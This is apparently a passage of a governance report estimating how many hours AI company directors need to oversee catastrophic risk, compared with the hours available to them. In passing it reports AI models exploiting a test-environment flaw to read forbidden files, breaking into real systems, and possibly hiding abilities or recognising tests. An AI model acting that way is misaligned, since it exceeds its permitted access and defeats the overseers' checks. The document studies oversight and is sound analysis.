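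Such estimates are unstable, even across surveys by the same consultancy, McKinsey. Directors reported spending 28 days a year on board work in 2011 and about 33 in a later survey, according to Chief Executive's *More Boards Are Focusing on Strategy Today, Survey Says*. McKinsey's *A time for boards to act* put the average at 24 days in a survey after that. Boards are unlikely to have cut their work by more than a quarter between those last two surveys.

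A starting point of 300 hours is therefore generous for an ordinary director, but reasonable for one at Anthropic or OpenAI, which are larger and more complicated than most companies in these surveys.

### OpenAI's five hours a week

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is the closest thing to a developer's own statement of its directors' hours. It lists an average of five hours a week for every outside director then serving, or about 260 hours over a full year, and no hours at related organisations. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the safety committee, are listed at the same five hours as directors who did not, and so is Sam Altman for his work on the nonprofit's board. Someone almost certainly entered one round number for everybody, so the return can't show how much extra time the safety committee took.

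The return also describes the board as it was before the restructuring of October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the commercial company's board. Five hours a week may have covered all of a director's board work before the restructuring, but those nine now have duties to two organisations. The foundation has since filed a newer return, but the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) covers the foundation's wealth and not its directors' hours.

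Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable figure, and none of its outside directors seems to have said publicly how much time the role takes.

### From total hours to hours for catastrophic risk

Directors in NACD's survey from about 2015 spent 73 of their 248 hours in meetings, 61 reading, 38 travelling, 30 talking informally with management, 19 on education, 8 at public events and 20 on other activities. At the same proportions, a director with 300 hours would spend 46 travelling and 34 on public events and other activities, leaving 220 for work that could include catastrophic risk. Reading would take 73 of those 220 hours and would have to cover board papers on every subject.

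Committees take a large part of what remains. In its 2023 survey, Spencer Stuart asked directors how many hours a month they spent on each main committee, including preparation. Among public company directors, 43% spent six hours or more a month on the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. The answers came in bands. Taking the midpoint of each, and assuming 12 hours a month for "10+", gives yearly averages of 71 hours for audit, 55 for pay and 45 for nominations and governance. Respondents gave hours for about two of these three committees on average. The ordinary director in the table below therefore sits on the audit committee and one of the other two, which is counted as 50 hours, the midpoint of their averages.

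These committee figures may be too high. Serving on two committees would take 121 hours, three-quarters of the 161 hours for meetings and reading in the scaled NACD breakdown, which leaves little time for the full board. Directors may give larger numbers when asked about each part of the job separately.

The table breaks full-board meetings down by topic, because deducting whole meetings and then deducting strategy would count the same hours twice. Strategy is the largest topic. *Three Areas Where Boards Spend Their Time But Don't See Results*, by O'Kelley, Fields and colleagues, reports a 2025 survey by the search firm Russell Reynolds in which 85% of directors ranked strategic planning among the two activities that took most of their board's time, and 35% named the choice of the next chief executive. These rankings don't measure hours, but Park Square's *What makes a high performing board*,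 which summarises a survey of directors, reports that directors on high-impact boards spend eight more working days a year on strategy than those on other boards. Five days, or 40 hours, is a cautious assumption for the total time a director spends on strategy each year.

McKinsey's *Toward a value-creating board* gives three days a year, or 24 hours, for organisational health and talent. In the table, this is assumed to include planning for the next chief executive. Park Square gives about four days, or 32 hours, for compliance on both strong and weak boards. The table includes only half of those 32 hours for a director on the audit committee, because much of that work probably happens in the committee.

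The safety committee member starts with more time, 328 hours. Chief Executive's *Is your Company's Board Working Hard Enough?* cites a McKinsey survey in which the most effective directors averaged that much, or 41 days. The member is not on the audit committee, so all 32 of their hours on finance and compliance are spent with the full board. They also sit on one other committee besides safety.

| Hours a year | Ordinary director | Safety committee member |
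|---|---|---|
| Total for one board | 300 | 328 |
| Travel | −46 | −46 |
| Public events and other activities | −34 | −34 |
| Finance and compliance | −87 | −32 |
| Pay committee or nominating committee | −50 | −50 |
| Strategy | −40 | −40 |
| Talent and the next chief executive | −24 | −24 |
| Left for all safety matters | 19 | 102 |
| Other safety matters, such as users' mental health | −6 | −34 |
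| **Left for catastrophic risk** | **13** | **68** |

The last deduction assumes that a third of safety work is unrelated to catastrophic risk. No developer has published this share, and it could easily be half in a year of lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots. That would reduce the committee member's time to 51 hours and the ordinary director's to about 10.

The committee member's 68 hours can be compared with the time directors spend on audit committees. If a safety committee took as much time as the average audit committee, each member would spend 71 hours a year on it, including 47 on catastrophic risk. The busiest 18% of public company directors spend at least ten hours a month on audit. At that rate, a safety committee member would have at least 80 hours a year for catastrophic risk. The 68-hour figure therefore assumes that members spend more time on the committee than most directors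 spend on audit, but less than the busiest 18% do.

The ordinary director's 13 hours is more likely too high than too low on an average board, because the table includes no time for political risk or cyberattacks by outsiders. In the Russell Reynolds survey, 66% of directors put cybersecurity and data privacy among their top three operational concerns. The director would also spend some of the 13 hours listening to management presentations. Directors told Spencer Stuart in 2024 that these presentations take up a large part of meetings and often leave too little time for discussion.

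Directors could have more time than the table shows, for two reasons. The travel figure dates from before video meetings became common, and halving it would free 23 hours. Strategy and safety also overlap at a frontier developer, since directors who discuss when to launch a model ought to discuss whether it is safe to launch. If a quarter of the strategy time went to such questions, an ordinary director would gain 10 hours for catastrophic risk, nearly doubling the total.

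### Why a frontier developer's board may have less time, or find more

A stock-market listing could use up all 19 hours that an ordinary director has for safety. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and that OpenAI reportedly plans to do so in 2027 or sooner. Directors share legal responsibility for what a company tells investors when it lists, so they have to read the documents carefully. Large financings also need their attention, and fast growth gives an audit committee more to check every quarter.

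Lawsuits also take time that a board can't plan for. In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial. Until the verdict, directors had to consider what they would do if the company lost its two most senior leaders and its legal structure at once, a question no board could leave entirely to lawyers.

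OpenAI's directors also run its charitable foundation, which in March 2026 planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain found in September that the foundation still had no chief executive. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, the commercial board must also have separate committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, each made up only of independent directors. Everyone on the safety committee except Kolter and Paul Christiano could be asked to join one of these.

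Anthropic's difficulty is that its board is small. Most US public companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition 2025 Edition* (2025). Anthropic had four outside directors in October 2026. If its audit, pay and nominating committees each had three outside members, and its safety and risk committee had two, those four directors would have to fill eleven seats. A safety committee member who also joined the audit committee would have about 31 hours for catastrophic risk, less than half the figure in the table.

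Someone who joins a safety committee may accept a heavier load than other directors, particularly if safety is the reason they joined. But Sikora warns that if directors' hours keep rising, people will start to question their independence, because a director who works at the company most of the week begins to look like a manager. Many directors also have demanding jobs elsewhere. In Spencer Stuart's *Nominating/Governance Chair Survey 2025* (2025), 29% of nominating committee chairs said at least one of their directors should be replaced. Of those, 22% said it was because the director was too busy outside the boardroom, which is about 6% of all the chairs.

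In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, however, 74% of directors said their meetings were long enough to cover the relevant topics, although 41% wanted more discussion of AI. But they were judging the agendas they had at the time, very few of which would have included a 186-page risk report.

### A range for each director

An ordinary director probably has between 5 and 30 hours a year for catastrophic risk. The upper figure is based on Spencer Stuart's 2023 average of 321 hours for public companies. After the same deductions, 40 hours remain for safety, of which 27 would go to catastrophic risk. With the 2024 average of 242 hours, the deductions exceed the total by 39 hours, so a director would have time for catastrophic risk only by neglecting something else. Even then, most boards would probably discuss it briefly. The lower figure is based on 45 minutes at each quarterly meeting and half an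 hour of reading beforehand.

A safety committee member probably has between 25 and 100 hours a year for catastrophic risk. If a member works the 260 hours a year implied by OpenAI's tax return, the deductions in the table leave 34 hours for safety, including 23 for catastrophic risk. A member with 328 hours and no other committee would have 152 hours for safety, including about 101 for catastrophic risk. The company would have to excuse that member from other committee work, and the member would have to find about 41 working days a year.

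## The estimate: hours needed against hours available

An outside director would have needed about 191 hours to read and question the material on Anthropic's releases, risk reports, policy changes and serious incidents in 2026. Hearing only management's summaries would have taken about 47 hours, and checking the evidence independently about 800. A safety committee member has roughly 68 hours a year for catastrophic risk, and an ordinary outside director has about 13. A committee member therefore has time to hear management's summary of everything, or to read and question about a third of it.

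### The calculation

For each kind of matter, multiply the number that arise in a year by the hours one director spends on each. Add up the results, then add a yearly allowance for learning the field. In symbols:

H = L + Σ nᵢ × (rᵢ + bᵢ + qᵢ + dᵢ)

H is the hours needed and L is the learning allowance. For each kind of matter, n is the number of such matters in a year, and r, b, q and d are the hours spent on reading, briefings, questions and deliberation. The hours for questions include writing them and studying the replies. Deliberation means discussion among the directors and any vote that ends it.

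The numbers come from Anthropic, which publishes more of them than OpenAI does. The hours are for one director who works through everything without dividing the questions among colleagues.

### How many matters arose in 2026

Anthropic made thirteen releases in 2026, counting paired models, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as one release. The reading times are based on eleven of these, leaving out the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. A dated list from systems-analysis.ru, *Anthropic's large language models*, shows releases on only six dates in 2025, so the pace more than doubled in a year.

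Six of the thirteen (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) count here as major because each appears to have been more capable than any model Anthropic had released before it. Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of these gains, and the step from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 was larger than the numbering suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, while the next-best model in the comparison scored 21.3%.

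The other seven releases did not advance the frontier. Anthropic says, for instance, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are harder to classify. They scored 64.3% and 69.2% on a demanding coding test, below Mythos Preview's 77.8%, but they were more widely available, since Mythos Preview was open only to invited partners. Wider access can matter more than a small difference in capability, so a board could reasonably treat both as major releases, which would add 12 hours to the time needed that year.

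A director would be unwise to skip the lesser releases altogether. On a single web page, Anthropic (2026) summarises its tests of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in ways that seem inconsistent. It rates Sonnet 5.5 level with or below Opus 5 on the ability to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But it describes Haiku 5.5 as "below" Opus 5 on new biological weapons and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. This matters because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards as Opus 5, not the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5. There may be a simple explanation, for example that the two comparisons used different tests. A director could spot the discrepancy in a few minutes and resolve it with one question.

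Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026, the fewest its policy allows in a full year, and two shorter risk documents, each on a single model. It changed its safety policy five times. Its board should have received four updates on staff complaints. The company also disclosed enough serious incidents for three reviews.

### One release, part by part

Reviewing a major release at questioning depth takes about eight hours, three of which are spent reading. The chapters on framework tests and cyberattacks, plus the pages on whether the model recognises tests or hides its abilities, come to 90 pages in the Fable 5 system card and 57 in the Fable 5.1 card. At the slower pace suited to technical material, these take 3.8 and 2.4 hours to read, respectively.

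| Hours for one major release | Light | Questioning | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.25 | 3 | 10 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Deliberation | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **8** | **20** |

The three hours for questions allow for three questions and two rounds of answers. There is plenty to ask about in the Fable 5.1 card. In it, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, and rates the incident low in severity. A director could ask who chose that rating, whether the same flaw existed in other test environments, and what the model was trying to do.

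For a full review, the director reads the whole system card and asks twice as many questions. The average card is 235 pages and takes about ten hours to read. A twenty-hour review is probably too short for a truly independent view of a new model, because it leaves almost no time for raw test data. It is workable only because the risk report contains the main argument and the system card mostly explains what has changed.

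Reviewing a lesser release closely enough to question it takes two hours. The first hour is enough to read the 23 pages on framework tests in the Opus 5 card, and the second covers a question and a short discussion. Reading and discussing the whole of such a card takes about ten hours.

### Hours for everything else

Questioning a risk report would take a director an estimated 16 hours: eight for reading, six for questions, and an hour each for a briefing and a discussion. A full review would take an estimated 100 hours, the low end of the range for a specialist review. Reading more slowly would not be a substitute for the fuller review. thezvi read the whole August report and still found many of the supporting claims about hidden misalignment hard to evaluate as an outsider. A director has better access than a commentator, but using it takes time.

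The two single-model documents take about four hours each at questioning depth, half of it reading. Their briefings and discussions belong to the releases they accompanied. Questions about the documents can be worthwhile even after publication. Three days after issuing its alignment update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staff had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. A director who asked exactly what the staff had tested could have learned this before the correction. The full figure of 60 hours each is the low end of the estimate for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report.

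A board needs three hours to question a policy change. The July version of Anthropic's policy is 21 pages long and takes about an hour to read, and a list of changes at the back shows directors where to look. The February rewrite needed more than three hours, and the April clarifications needed less. Complaint updates take an hour each, although nobody outside the company knows how long the updates are.

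Hours for incidents need more careful estimating, because directors read about some incidents twice. The three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems get the full 18 hours of a questioning review. The gap in the contractors' biological filters gets 11 hours, and the contractors' misuse of a key probably needs no more than that. At full depth, the break-ins take 88 hours and the two contractor failures take 44 hours each, assuming two hours' work a week over five months for each failure.

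Learning time is the least certain input. In NACD's survey of about 2015, directors' education time, scaled up to a 300-hour year, came to 23 hours across every subject a board deals with. This estimate allows 10 hours a year for light review, 30 for questioning review and 80 for full review, all on AI risk alone. A layperson needs roughly 30 hours, or two and a half hours a month, to think of technical questions like METR's about written reasoning. Even 80 hours, or two working weeks, would not give a lawyer a virologist's expertise.

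### The totals

| Matter | Number in 2026 | Light, hours each | Questioning, hours each | Full, hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major release | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Lesser release | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Risk report | 2 | 2 | 16 | 100 |
| Risk document on a single model | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 60 |
| Change to the safety policy | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Update on staff complaints | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Incident with its own investigation | 1 | 3 | 18 | 88 |
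| Incident described in a risk report | 2 | 3 | 11 | 44 |
| Learning the field | Yearly | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| **Total for the year** | | **47** | **191** | **804** |

Of the 191 hours at questioning depth, reading takes 56, questions take about 60, briefings and discussions take about 45, and learning takes 30. A board that budgets only for reading will allow less than a third of the time its directors need.

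The counts and the reading time are the best-supported parts of the estimate. The numbers of releases, risk reports and policy changes come from Anthropic's publications. Most of the 56 hours of reading is based on page counts and laboratory studies of reading speed, although the lengths of five system cards are assumed and the size of a complaint update is a guess. The number of incidents depends on what the company found and chose to disclose, and on what counts as serious.

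The other 135 hours are based on judgement. METR's exchanges with Anthropic show that second rounds of questions can change the answers, but they don't show that half an hour is the right time to spend on each one. No evidence establishes how long a briefing should be or how much time to allow for learning. The full figures have the weakest support, because they depend on assumptions about the size of METR's teams and the weekly hours of Boeing's directors.

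The totals also leave out several smaller duties. Under its policy, Anthropic consults the board when it selects outside reviewers. The board is also one of four parties that can declare the public version of a risk report "significantly redacted", a finding that can trigger an outside review. To judge that, a director has to compare the public report with the original. These duties might add five hours in a normal year. Anthropic removed another possible burden in October 2024 when it changed its testing rules, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

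### What fits into the hours available

| | Ordinary director | Safety committee member |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available, central estimate | 13 | 68 |
| Hours available, range | 5–30 | 25–100 |
| Light review (47 hours) as a multiple of the central estimate | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Questioning review (191 hours) | 15 | 2.8 |
| Full review (804 hours) | 62 | 12 |

An ordinary director does not have time for even a light review of everything. Thirteen hours would cover summaries of both risk reports, the five policy changes and the break-ins. The one hour left over would not be enough to review any of the year's thirteen releases or to learn the field. The director could still vote responsibly on the policy changes, but would have to trust the committee on the rest.

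A committee member who chooses carefully can do much more. Questioning reviews of both risk reports and the break-ins take 50 hours. Light reviews of the six major releases and the five policy changes take another 17, bringing the total to 67. That would let the member read the main argument closely and follow up on the worst failure of the year. But the member would hear only summaries of the new models and have no time for the lesser releases, the contractor failures, staff complaints or learning. A member without technical training might do better to take some hours from one risk report and use them to learn the subject.

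A questioning review of everything would take a committee member 123 more hours than the central estimate, or about 15 working days. If all of that time went to catastrophic risk, the member's total board time would rise from 328 to 451 hours, or 56 days a year. That is a heavy part-time workload, but it is within the 40 to 60 days that Egon Zehnder reports for board chairs. The extra days would have to be protected from other board business. When Spencer Stuart asked directors which subjects needed more discussion, 69% named long-term strategy and performance, and about half named talent and the choice of the next chief executive.

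Full review would take one person 804 hours, or twenty weeks of full-time work, and that person would also need the skills of several specialists.

OpenAI's committee has a different mix of work, because the company's rules do not entitle its members to anything like Anthropic's risk reports. Suppose OpenAI also makes six major releases a year and has one incident on the scale of the Hugging Face one. Adding four quarterly reports of employees' disclosures and 30 hours of learning brings the total to 100 hours at questioning depth. That is the top of the range for a committee member, and it does not include the regular technical reports that members receive.

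### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. All results are for questioning review, where the starting estimate is 191 hours.

| Input | Lower case | Hours | Higher case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Half as many | 160 | Twice as many | 253 |
| Questions | Half as many | 161 | Twice as many | 252 |
| Incidents | None | 151 | Twice as many | 231 |
| Learning | 10 hours, for a technical director | 171 | 60 hours, for a newcomer without technical training | 221 |
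| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | 163 | 88 words a minute | 211 |
| Risk reports | Two (no change) | 191 | Four | 223 |

The release rate affects the estimate most, and it could plausibly halve or double. Halving it would return Anthropic to about its 2025 pace, and doubling it would repeat the increase from 2025 to 2026. Directors have little control over the rate unless they are willing to delay launches.

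The number of questions directors ask affects the estimate almost as much, but directors can choose that number. Halving it would save 30 hours but leave more of management's answers unexamined. A director short of time would do better to drop questions about less important releases than to accept management's first answers about a risk report.

Reading speed has a limited effect on the estimate. A director who could read a system card as fast as ordinary non-fiction would need 28 fewer hours, which is less than the learning allowance for a year. One who reads at the slow end of the normal range, with that speed halved again for difficult text, would need 20 more hours.

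The table understates how much time incidents could take, because a single incident can escalate. If the break-ins had led to an inquiry like Boeing's, the director would have needed 70 more hours, which is more than doubling the release rate would add.

A member with technical training needs 20 fewer hours than the standard allowance and 50 fewer than a newcomer's. The training probably also improves the questions the member asks, which the formula doesn't measure. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano may therefore get more from the same number of hours than their colleagues, although both would need to spend some of their learning time on weapons.

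Even in the most favourable case, with a technically trained director who reads at ordinary speed and a year with half as many releases and no serious incidents, questioning everything still takes about 80 hours. A committee member at the top of the range has 100 hours and could manage that, but the central estimate for a member is 68 hours, and an ordinary director would fall far short of the 80 needed.

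The depth of review affects the estimate more than any of these inputs. Questioning review takes 144 hours more than light review, and full review takes 613 hours more than questioning review.

### How this compares with published figures

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of the time its directors spend on AI safety. Surveys of ordinary companies mostly cover whether boards discuss AI at all. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors said their full boards set aside agenda time for AI. In another survey, published in *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), 31% of respondents said AI was not on the agenda, down from 45% in the previous round. A third were dissatisfied with or concerned about how much time their boards gave it, and 66% said their boards had little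 or no knowledge or experience of AI.

These figures describe companies that mainly buy and use AI, so they are little help in estimating how many hours a developer's board needs. But they suggest that a director who joins from an ordinary board will probably need most of the learning allowance.

*The Board AI Oversight Calendar*, from the consultancy The Thinking Company, recommends a yearly education session of two to three hours for the whole board, designed for directors without technical training. The session covers regulation and company strategy as well as the technology, and the recommendation is based on the firm's own judgement and advisory work. Thirty hours is at least ten times as much. That seems reasonable for directors supervising a company that has to decide whether its model could help someone make a weapon, rather than one that only uses a model.

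Committee work is a better comparison. Spread evenly over the year, the 191 hours needed for a questioning review of catastrophic risk come to about 16 hours a month. Only 18% of public company directors in Spencer Stuart's survey spent at least ten hours a month on audit, so the review would take more time than most directors give to audit.

### When everything arrives in one month

The worst problem is that the work arrives unevenly, which yearly totals don't show. A director with 300 hours a year has an average of 25 hours a month for all board business. At questioning depth, a major release takes 8 hours, a risk report 16 and a serious incident 18, so a month with all three would take 42 hours. At full depth, the three would take 208 hours, more than a full-time job.

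Part of the incident work can wait. On the Hugging Face timetable, a director would spend about 10 of the 18 hours in the first month, on four briefings and two rounds of questions. The rest would come after investigators had published their findings. That lowers the month's total to 34 hours. At full depth, spreading the inquiry over five months lowers the month's total to about 137 hours, or nearly three and a half working weeks.

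Anthropic had a month much like this in August 2026. On August 10, Casar's office announced that members of Congress had demanded information about the company's security incidents. The risk report came out on August 14 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. In their follow-up letter, the members complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, or which models and tests its search of 141,006 runs had covered. Directors needed those answers too, because Anthropic was about to release a model with stronger cyber abilities than any it had released before.

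The three matters overlapped, which would have saved some time, because an answer about the test environments could have helped a director judge the incidents, the risk report and the new model. But Anthropic's risk report had a cut-off of July 15 and was a month out of date when it appeared. thezvi remarked that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. During that month, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A director would have had to ask what had changed since the cut-off as well as what the report contained.

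The estimate includes no time for other unexpected events in the same weeks, though a board could hardly ignore them. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US government export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to systems-analysis.ru. The government lifted the controls on June 30, the day Anthropic released Sonnet 5.

Saving up hours in quiet months would help only a little. Directors can do some of their learning early and agree in advance on what would justify a pause, but they cannot read reports before staff write them or ask about incidents before they happen. A committee member has on average less than 6 hours a month for catastrophic risk, so a month that needed 34 hours would take half the year's hours. The member has about 27 hours a month for all board work, so even dropping every other subject that month would leave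 them about seven hours short.

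## What a board can leave to staff, outside reviewers and software

If other people do most of the reading and questioning, a committee member with 68 hours may not need the estimated 191. A director's job is to oversee management rather than redo its work, and nobody expects an airline's directors to inspect the engines. Delaware law largely supports this kind of reliance on others. It is harder in practice at AI companies, which mostly lack the standards, licensed specialists and regulators that directors in other industries can rely on.

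### What the law lets directors leave to others

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. A director outside the safety committee who relies on it to review the system cards is therefore probably protected.

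This protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, at a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and had not studied the agreement. The court wrote that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Delaware soon let companies shield directors from damages for mere carelessness, but the case should still worry anyone who approves a model after a short spoken summary.

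Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to monitor the company. The duty to monitor comes from *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, but he expected such claims to be among the hardest in corporate law to win. Under later rulings, shareholders must show that directors made no real attempt to build a system, or built one and knowingly ignored it.

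In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), such a claim survived the company's motion to dismiss. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders, managers had received positive listeria tests for years without telling the board, which had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with government rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court said the directors still had to make their own effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk at a company that made only ice cream.

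The 2021 Boeing ruling dealt directly with how directors used their time. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that, on the facts alleged, the board had not regularly set aside meeting time for aircraft safety until after the second 737 MAX crash. No committee was responsible for safety, and managers chose what to report. When managers did mention safety, directors accepted their assurances without pressing for more. The case settled before a trial could test these allegations. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

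Neither court set a number of hours. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and minutes that record a discussion would probably meet the standard, even if each director did only a light review. A light review is less likely to protect directors who know of specific warnings, because they can also lose such a case by ignoring a known problem. After the contractor gap and the break-ins, Anthropic's directors can hardly treat a failure of safeguards as unthinkable. But these rulings decide when shareholders can recover money from directors, so a director can meet the standard and still approve a dangerous model.

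### The audit committee comparison

Zico Kolter has compared OpenAI's safety committee with an audit committee, according to Buteau's digest of his interviews. An audit committee supervises the finance staff and outside accountants who check the invoices. Similarly, Kolter said, safety committee members meet before a major release to go over the safeguards and third parties' reports. He also wants reviewers to stay close enough to the researchers that the last meeting brings no surprises, which takes time throughout the year.

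At a large American company, outside auditors may work about 140 hours for every hour the audit committee spends. These companies often pay their auditors more than $10 million a year. At an assumed average of $250 an hour, $10 million would buy 40,000 hours of work, while four committee members at 71 hours each would spend 284 hours a year.

METR-style reviews of two risk reports a year would take 200 to 800 hours. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee have about 136 hours between them, so they would get 1.5 to 6 hours of outside review for each hour of their own. Even if the assumed audit fee is several times too high, that is far less outside work per hour than an audit committee gets.

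Auditors also work within a system that took decades to build. They apply common accounting and auditing standards, while AI developers have no agreed test of how much evidence makes a risk "low". Firms that audit listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work, and investors can sue them over a faulty opinion. Safety reviewers have no equivalent licence, inspector or established liability to the public. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board's audit committee hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor. Anthropic's executives choose its safety reviewers, although they must consult the board and get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

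In its 2023 inspections, the audit oversight board found that licensed auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it examined. It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors catch some of these failures, but nobody inspects METR's reviews in this way, so a company board that relies on those reviews has to judge their quality itself.

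### What nuclear plants do

Nuclear safety reviewers do work closer to Kolter's, because they look for rare disasters rather than accounting errors. American plants have used safety review boards, groups of senior specialists who examine a plant's operation independently of the people running it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older standard licence terms called for these boards to meet at least every six months. Members had to cover subjects from reactor engineering to metallurgy, and only a minority of the quorum could be people responsible for running the plant. The boards reviewed changes to the plant, rule violations and serious operating faults.

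Those terms specified meetings rather than hours. If a member spends a day reading before each meeting and three days at the plant, two meetings take 64 hours a year. That is close to the 68 hours an AI safety committee member has. But the nuclear specialist already knows the field and returns to much the same reactor, while Anthropic's directors had thirteen new releases to consider in 2026.

The nuclear reviewers also have more backup from other overseers. The commission stations at least two inspectors at each site and can order a plant to shut down. Teams from an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, make separate visits. These checks still failed at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a review board and resident inspectors while leaking acid ate through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, only a thin lining was left to hold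 in the coolant.

### A staff that answers to the board

A safety committee could hire its own analysts, whom only the committee could dismiss. One full-time analyst works about 1,800 hours a year, more than twice the 804 needed for a full review of everything. Nobody is likely to know virology, machine learning and computer security equally well, so three analysts would be more realistic than one.

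Suppose the analysts read all the documents, draft the questions and pursue the answers, and a director then reads a quarter of the material and spends half as long on questions. Reading falls from 56 hours to 14, and questions from about 60 hours to 30. Meeting the analysts for an hour a month adds 12 hours, so the director's yearly total falls from 191 hours to 131. The analysts would help most in a month like August 2026, because they could work full-time when the directors could not.

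Audit committees already have the legal power to hire their own advisers at the company's expense. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced a comparable staff for its safety committee, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work at an AI company. METR's exchanges show that people with time, expertise and access can find errors that readers of a summary would miss. However, such a staff would filter the evidence once more before directors saw it. Analysts who spend years among a company's engineers may also come to share their assumptions, and directors may never hear about questions the analysts didn't think to ask.

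### Outside reviewers

Outside reviews save a director little time. With a good review, a director might need only four hours for the risk report and four for questions, but would also spend two hours reading the review and one talking to the reviewers. The usual two hours for a briefing and a discussion bring the total to 13 hours per report instead of 16. For two reports, that reduces the year's total from 191 hours to 185. The main benefit is depth, because the director can draw on 100 to 400 hours of specialist work.

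Anthropic's policy requires these outside reviewers to have experience with dangerous-capability tests and to know how such tests can mislead. Their organisation's revenue, reputation and success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have financial interests in Anthropic. Different specialists can review different sections, as long as at least one outsider reviews each section.

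Reviewers judge the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and can recommend ways to reduce the risk. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its safety decisions were right.

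Outside reviews of the August 2026 risk report were done on less demanding terms and published late. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, which the policy does not let it do with a formal review. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change. The review came out on October 20, 67 days after the risk report.

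METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A director who wanted an independent opinion before the first three launches would have needed METR to share its findings privately. METR's doubt would not have triggered a compulsory review under the policy, because that can happen only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

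Placing reviewers inside the company could shorten the delay. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic hasn't said that all six will work there full-time for a year, but if they did, they would put in 10,800 hours, more than thirteen times what one director needs for full review.

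Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model alone. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if this argument were accepted, but the timeline of the Hugging Face incident supports its case.

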